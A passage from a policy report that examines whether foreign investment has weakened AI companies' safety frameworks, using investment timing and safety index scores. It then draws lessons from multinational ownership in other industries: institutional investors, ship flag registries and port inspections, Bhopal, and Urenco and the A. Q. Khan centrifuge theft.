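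| xAI | December 2024: Qatar Investment Authority and MGX | February 2025: draft framework; August 2025: final version without the draft's specific capability thresholds |

Some of these dates look suspicious. Anthropic accepted money from MGX and dropped its central promise in the same month, and OpenAI loosened its framework about two weeks after announcing the SoftBank deal.

But Anthropic revises its policy often. Between January 2025 and May 2026, it published new versions in five of the seventeen months and received investments from foreign funds in three. If the three investments had fallen in random months, there would be about a 68% chance that at least one fell in the same month as a revision, and about a 19% chance that two or more did, as actually happened. Investment rounds and policy revisions also take months to prepare, so the announcement dates don't show which began first.

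More capable models may lead a company both to raise foreign money and to rewrite its safety policy. They cost more to train, so the company needs more investors. They also come closer to the thresholds in its policy, so its old promises become harder to keep. The company would then do both at about the same time even if no investor had mentioned safety.

xAI's dates support opposite stories. The Gulf funds invested two months before it published its first draft framework, and eight months before it removed the thresholds from that framework. Someone who wanted to praise the funds could cite the first change, and someone who wanted to blame them could cite the second.

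Google DeepMind and Meta had no new investment from foreign funds, but they also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is the best evidence against blaming foreign shareholders. If all four companies retreated, whether or not a sovereign fund had just invested in them, competition is a simpler explanation.

The scores allow a similar check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in July, before Anthropic and xAI raised new foreign money and SoftBank completed its investment in OpenAI.

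| Company | New foreign funding between the two indexes | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| xAI | Yes | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | No | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |

The three companies with new foreign funding changed by −0.13 on average and the other two by +0.26. The difference gives an apparent effect of about −0.38, which would mean that foreign money made safety worse. Excluding xAI reduces the apparent effect to about −0.16.

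xAI had other troubles that year. SpaceX bought it, it failed to return the survey, and the experts criticised it over reports that Grok had produced sexualised images of minors. The institute had also added indicators for serious incidents and military use since the previous edition, so part of the change may come from the questions and not from the companies. A difference of 0.16 between four companies is too small to interpret.

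### A study that would do better

Researchers could start by collecting every version of every framework since 2023 and removing the companies' names. Two readers who didn't know the owners would then judge separately whether each revision changed what the company promises, how well outsiders can check it, and how easily the company can withdraw it. A single score wouldn't show that a revision such as Anthropic's version 3.0 promised less but let outsiders check more.

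For each investment, the researchers would record when talks began, when the deal closed and which rights the investor obtained. They would compare foreign investors with American investors that put in similar sums on similar terms, so that they don't mistake the effect of needing money for the effect of taking it from abroad. They would also look at policy revisions in the year before each deal, because an investor can't have caused a company to start loosening its policy before the investor arrived.

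The most informative cases would be those where someone outside the company decided whether a foreign investor could invest. If officials made one fund give up its board observer but let a similar fund keep one, a later difference between the two companies they invested in would be easier to attribute to the observer. Such pairs are rare, and the government's reasons for treating the funds differently might also explain the difference.

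With so few companies to compare, the researchers would probably still need private evidence. Board minutes and correspondence could show whether an investor asked the company to change a test, a threshold or a release date, and how the company replied. Companies have little reason to hand over such records voluntarily, so the records may be most likely to become public through a court case or an official investigation.

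## What multinational ownership did to safety in older industries

There are too few frontier AI companies to show reliably how foreign ownership affects safety. Older industries have thousands of foreign-owned companies and decades of records. Some of their failures also led to court cases that made internal documents public.

Older industries are a limited guide to AI. A chemical plant stays where its owner built it, and inspectors can visit it, whereas a developer can copy a model to another country in hours. Researchers can also count past accidents in older industries, but many of the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks address haven't happened. The older cases are therefore better evidence of how owners, parent companies and governments behave than of how much danger their behaviour would create in AI.

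### Foreign shareholders and the norms they bring

Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2018), in *Do Institutional Investors Drive Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension plans, which invest other people's money. Their main sample, in a paper that appeared in a finance journal in 2019, covers 3,277 companies from 41 countries outside the United States between 2004 and 2013. They scored each company's environmental and social performance on 148 items from a commercial database, in areas such as emissions, human rights, and health and safety. Then they tested whether companies with more institutional ownership had better scores a year later:

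log(score) = *β* × (institutional share of ownership a year earlier) + controls

The controls included the company's size, debt, profitability, country and industry. For environmental scores, *β* was 0.268. A company with institutional ownership one standard deviation (16.8 percentage points) higher would therefore score about 0.168 × 0.268 = 4.5% higher. The difference for social scores was 2.1%. With the database's own weighting of the items, the differences were 6.8% for environmental scores and 8.2% for social scores.

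The researchers found little sign that investors had simply bought shares in companies that already behaved well, because past ownership predicted later scores but not the reverse. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 provided another test, because it suddenly made weak environmental policies look expensive. Among oil, gas and mining companies, those with more institutional ownership before the spill improved their environmental scores more afterwards. There was no such effect on social scores, which the spill gave investors no new reason to worry about.

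The investors seem to have worked mostly in private. In Canada, the one country where Dyck and colleagues could collect full records, shareholders made only 147 environmental and social proposals over the whole period. About 45% of the environmental ones succeeded, but only 6% of those successes came to a vote. A fund could similarly change an AI company's safety policy without leaving a public record, whether it wanted more caution or less.

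The investor's home country mattered a great deal. The researchers ranked countries' norms by their environmental results, labour laws and people's answers to an international survey of values. Foreign investors from countries with strong norms raised companies' environmental and social scores, while those from countries with weak norms generally didn't. Replacing weak-norm foreign investors with strong-norm ones would raise a company's environmental score by about 7.4% and its social score by 5.2%. When the researchers grouped investors by region, only the Europeans had a clear positive effect. American investors had no significant effect even on American companies.

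A small model in the paper explains why. An investment manager chooses a company's level of performance, *x*. The level *m* would make the most money, and the level *n* is what people in the manager's community think is right. The manager gives the community's view a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and chooses *x* to maximise

−(1 − *w*)(*x* − *m*)² − *w*(*x* − *n*)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives *x* = (1 − *w*)*m* + *wn*, a weighted average of the two levels. If *m* is 40, *n* is 70 and *w* is 0.2, the manager aims for 46. If the community would instead be content with 30, the manager aims for 38, which is less than the 40 that profit alone would justify. By the same logic, a fund from a country that wants AI quickly could make a company less careful than a purely commercial investor would.

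Nobody has ranked countries by their norms on AI risk, so the model doesn't predict what funds from Abu Dhabi or Singapore will do. Dyck and colleagues also excluded government agencies when they compared types of investor. Pension plans from almost every country raised scores, which is mildly encouraging about a shareholder such as Ontario Teachers'. But small stakes should have small effects. At the rate estimated for environmental scores, a 1% stake, like the one GIC reportedly has in Anthropic, would be associated with a score only about 0.3% higher.

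Bocconi University, where one of the researchers worked, argued that the findings cast doubt on rules that deter foreign ownership. The findings support that argument only for owners whose home countries have strong norms, and governments write many of these rules to prevent espionage, which the study didn't examine. Later work on American funds is less encouraging about investors' influence. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* that socially responsible funds chose companies with better conduct but didn't improve that conduct.

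### One environmental standard for every factory

Multinational companies can also apply a strict standard abroad, whoever owns their shares. Dowell, Hart and Yeung (2000), in *Do Corporate Global Environmental Standards Create or Destroy Market Value?*, studied large American manufacturing and mining companies between 1994 and 1997. According to TIAS's *Corporate environmental standards create market value* (2008), they included only the 89 with operations in poorer countries, because environmental regulation tended to be much weaker there. Those companies could most easily have lowered their standards abroad.

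Dowell told Benefits Canada that only about 30% of the multinationals in the study followed whatever environmental standards each host country allowed. After the researchers adjusted for other influences on market value, companies with a global standard were worth about $10 billion more than those that followed local standards. INFORMS's *Tough Environmental Standards Yield Unexpected Profits for Multinationals, Study Reports* (2000) quotes their conclusion that global standards aren't a liability that depresses a company's value.

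It is less clear that the standards raised the companies' value, since good management could make a company both cleaner and more profitable. According to edie's *Tough environmental standards lead to high profits*, the researchers couldn't determine whether environmental measures in one year raised a company's value in the next.

Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Exporting Pollution*, showed that companies based in countries with strict environmental policies emitted more of their carbon dioxide in countries with weaker ones, although their worldwide emissions were lower. An AI company could similarly run one set of tests on each model for all markets, as the Brussels effect predicts, but try out a version with fewer safeguards in the most lenient country.

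### Ships and the flags they choose

Shipowners have an unusually free choice of regulator. On the high seas, a ship is subject mainly to the law of its flag state, the country that registered it. Some countries have open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". An owner compares the registries' taxes, fees and rules on crews and safety, sets up a local company if the registry requires one, and transfers the ship's registration without the ship having to visit the country.

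According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), the three largest ship registries at the start of 2026 were Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which together had about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity. The three largest shipowning countries were Greece, China and Japan.

Other governments can't do much about an owner's choice of flag. International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define one. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) explains that an international tribunal refused to let governments use the lack of a genuine link to challenge a ship's registration.

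Governments have more power over ships that enter their ports. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect ships under any foreign flag and can detain unsafe ones until their owners fix them. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions in 2025, a rate of 4.18%, and 19 bans from the region's ports.

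The Paris MoU also ranks flags. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the benchmark and puts a flag on its black list if the number of detentions over three years is too high to be plausibly bad luck. For a flag with *N* inspections, the limit is

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93).

Inspectors detained ships flying Cameroon's flag 44 times in 138 inspections, when the limit for that many inspections is 15 detentions. The ranking gives owners a reason to prefer a reputable flag, because inspectors choose ships by risk and the flag is part of the risk calculation.

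| Flag | Open registry | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | Yes | 299 | 0 | 0% |
| Denmark | No | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% |
| Greece | No | 544 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Malta | Yes | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% |
| Marshall Islands | Yes | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | Yes | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | Yes | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | Yes | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
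| Cameroon | Yes | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

Both the best and the worst flags in the table are open registries. ITF's *Current registries listed as FOCs*, a list of flags of convenience from an international federation of transport unions, includes both the Cayman Islands and Cameroon. The way a registry is run is therefore a much better guide to a ship's condition than foreign ownership is. The five largest open registries also did well in the shipping industry's own assessment, with at most one negative mark each on 19 criteria, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026).

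Inspectors elsewhere came to similar conclusions about the worst flags. Tokyo MoU's *Flag performance list 2025* (2026), which covers the Asia-Pacific region, shows that 52 of 218 inspections of Cameroon-flagged ships, or 24%, led to detention. These rates probably overstate the danger of the average ship, because inspectors target riskier ships.

Inspections seem to improve the ships that receive them. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff's *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* examined 874 repeat inspections in Swedish data from 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer deficiencies at the next inspection. Some of that fall may be chance, since a ship that looks unusually bad at one inspection will often look more normal at the next. Owners can also try to avoid attention by changing a ship's flag, the country where it is registered. Cariou and Wolff's *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence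 Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (2011) found in data on 7,500 vessels that ships in worse condition were more likely to change flag.

A ship that never enters port escapes the system. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate that about 600 tankers, roughly 17% of the world's total, belong to a "shadow fleet" that often carries sanctioned oil and avoids foreign ports. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* describes how some registries make this easier by accepting ships with few checks on who owns them. Gabon let a company in the United Arab Emirates run its registry, which by 2024 was growing faster than any other. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that other governments should be free to disregard a flag when its state is unwilling to control its ships, but not merely because the state is small or far from the ships' owners.

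The country where people use a product can thus regulate what the country of registration doesn't. The EU AI Act works on the same principle, but European testers may need American permission to see an American model, while port inspectors can board a ship without asking the country where it's registered. The Act is also harder to enforce against a developer that has no staff or revenue in Europe and lets anyone download its model's weights, much as a port has no power over a tanker that stays at sea. Developers can't change countries as easily as ships change flags. When Manus moved to Singapore, Chinese regulators still treated its technology as theirs to control.

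### Bhopal and the majority shareholder

The worst accident in the history of the chemical industry happened at a plant with a foreign majority owner. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from the plant, in Bhopal in central India. Official counts eventually exceeded 5,000 deaths, and some other estimates are above 15,000. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, which was 50.9% owned by its American parent, Union Carbide. Institutions under the Indian government's control held about 22% of the shares, and other Indian investors held the rest.

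As majority shareholder, Union Carbide could choose directors and insist on safety spending at its Indian subsidiary, and it knew about problems at the subsidiary's Bhopal plant. Its American engineers inspected the plant in 1982 and warned that a serious release of toxic material was possible. Union Carbide also ran a plant at Institute, West Virginia, that handled the same chemical and had computerised monitoring, while workers at Bhopal relied on manual gauges.

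Several protections at Bhopal weren't working on the night of the leak. Managers had shut down the refrigeration system meant to keep the chemical cold. The flare tower, which should have burned off escaping gas, was out of service for repairs. The scrubber, which should have neutralised the gas, was on standby and couldn't have handled so large a release. The plant was losing money and had cut staff and maintenance.

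Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker deliberately let water into the tank at Bhopal. Many Indian investigators and campaigners blame careless washing of pipes and poor maintenance. The cause matters for deciding who was guilty, but much less for judging the plant's safety, because refrigeration and a working flare would have helped in either case. American standards didn't guarantee safety either. In August 1985, a leak of other chemicals at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent about 135 people to hospital.

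The Indian government sued Union Carbide in New York over the Bhopal gas leak and argued that a multinational with a hazardous plant should answer for it as a single enterprise. The company replied that its subsidiary was a separate business, and that Indians managed it and had done the detailed design work. A federal judge sent the case to India in 1986 because he thought Indian courts were the right place to hear it. The parties settled in 1989 for $470 million, though India had sought about $3 billion. An Indian court convicted seven former managers of the subsidiary in 2010, but no court has decided after a full trial whether the parent was liable for the disaster.

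Union Carbide had enough control to demand better protection at the plant, but it was legally separate enough to dispute its responsibility afterwards. The state-controlled shareholders didn't secure that protection either, although their government also regulated the plant. This is a reason not to assume that a sovereign fund will protect the public just because a state owns it.

A model's weights are the same in Virginia and Abu Dhabi, so an AI company wouldn't normally have an inferior foreign plant as Union Carbide did. But the protections around the model can differ. If a local partner runs the model in its own data centre, its staff may decide who can reach the weights, how quickly to install a security fix and whether anyone watches for misuse at night. A safety commitment that names only "the company", and not its subsidiaries and partners, allows an argument like Union Carbide's.

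### Urenco and the stolen centrifuge designs

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands tried to settle such questions in advance when they agreed to enrich uranium together. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same gas centrifuges can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and Urenco, the company they created under it, still operates.

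The treaty, whose text is in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gave each country the right to an equal share in the business. It also set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. The committee decides by unanimous vote, so any government can veto a proposal on these subjects, among others:

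- safeguards to check that nobody diverts the technology or uranium to weapons
- secrecy and security procedures
- transfers of information, licences, equipment or materials to other countries

The committee can issue directives that the company must carry out. Urenco's *Annual Report 2022* notes that the committee has no role in daily operations, so the governments have power over safeguards without having to manage the business.

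These rules are much harder to withdraw than most AI safety commitments. The treaty took effect on 19 July 1971. No government could give notice of withdrawal for ten years, and the notice period was a further year, so the earliest possible exit was July 1982. Even after a withdrawal, the existing safeguards and secrecy rules would continue until the parties had arranged replacements. A government that stayed in the treaty couldn't respond to a refusal from the committee by pursuing commercial centrifuge enrichment on its own.

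Requiring unanimity makes existing rules harder to loosen or tighten. Suppose each of the three governments would independently approve a risky export 80% of the time. All three would approve it only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. A tighter safeguard with the same odds of approval from each government would also pass only about 51% of the time. The veto had some effect in practice. In the late 1970s, Dutch politicians delayed approval of uranium deliveries to Brazil because they wanted stricter controls on the plutonium its reactors would produce, but the Netherlands eventually consented.

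The veto did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant helping translate secret documents on an advanced German centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers, which became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but he won on appeal because the authorities hadn't served the summons properly.

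The three governments had promised in the treaty not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and had agreed on common security procedures. But the effectiveness of those procedures depended on the checks at a subcontractor in Amsterdam. Sharing the work also made the theft more valuable, because it gave a Dutch firm's employee access to a German design. If three partners each have an independent 2% chance of losing the same secret, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

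Theft doesn't require shared ownership. Linwei Ding, for example, took his files from a single American company. Vetting staff by access, as now proposed for AI companies, could have stopped Khan without a ban on foreign staff, because it would have focused on the German documents he was translating. Urenco's owners later let a French company use their centrifuges, but only as "black boxes" that it can run without learning how to build them. AI companies similarly let customers abroad use a model over the internet without giving them the weights.

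### Proposals for a jointly owned AI developer

The nuclear industry has also inspired plans for joint ownership in AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) openly borrows from nuclear institutions. It proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together in a public-private partnership, at sites with extensive security. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, and then bring in the remaining frontier projects. Belfield thinks this could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or a single state. He also envisages eventual agreements with adversaries.

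Two further institutions would support the partnership. An international agency would monitor national AI rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material, and countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. Belfield considers chips easier to control than nuclear equipment because only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in making them, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for nuclear goods. The plan assumes that AI progress will keep requiring more and more computing power. If developers could build equally capable models with far fewer chips, refusing to sell chips would be a weaker penalty.

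A joint AI developer would need to settle who has a say over safeguards and access. The Treaty of Almelo settled this with a veto. In a US-led project, allies might provide part of the funding and still have no say over either. They could then lose access in an evening, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June 2026. A veto like Almelo's would protect them better, but it would also let a single government block a stricter test.

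Security would be harder still. Combining frontier projects would leave fewer sites to guard, but a thief who got into one could take every partner's best work. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could yet reliably stop criminal syndicates or its own insiders. Khan never worked for Urenco itself, so the partners would also have to apply their rules to the cloud providers, chip suppliers and contractors that handle the project's secrets.
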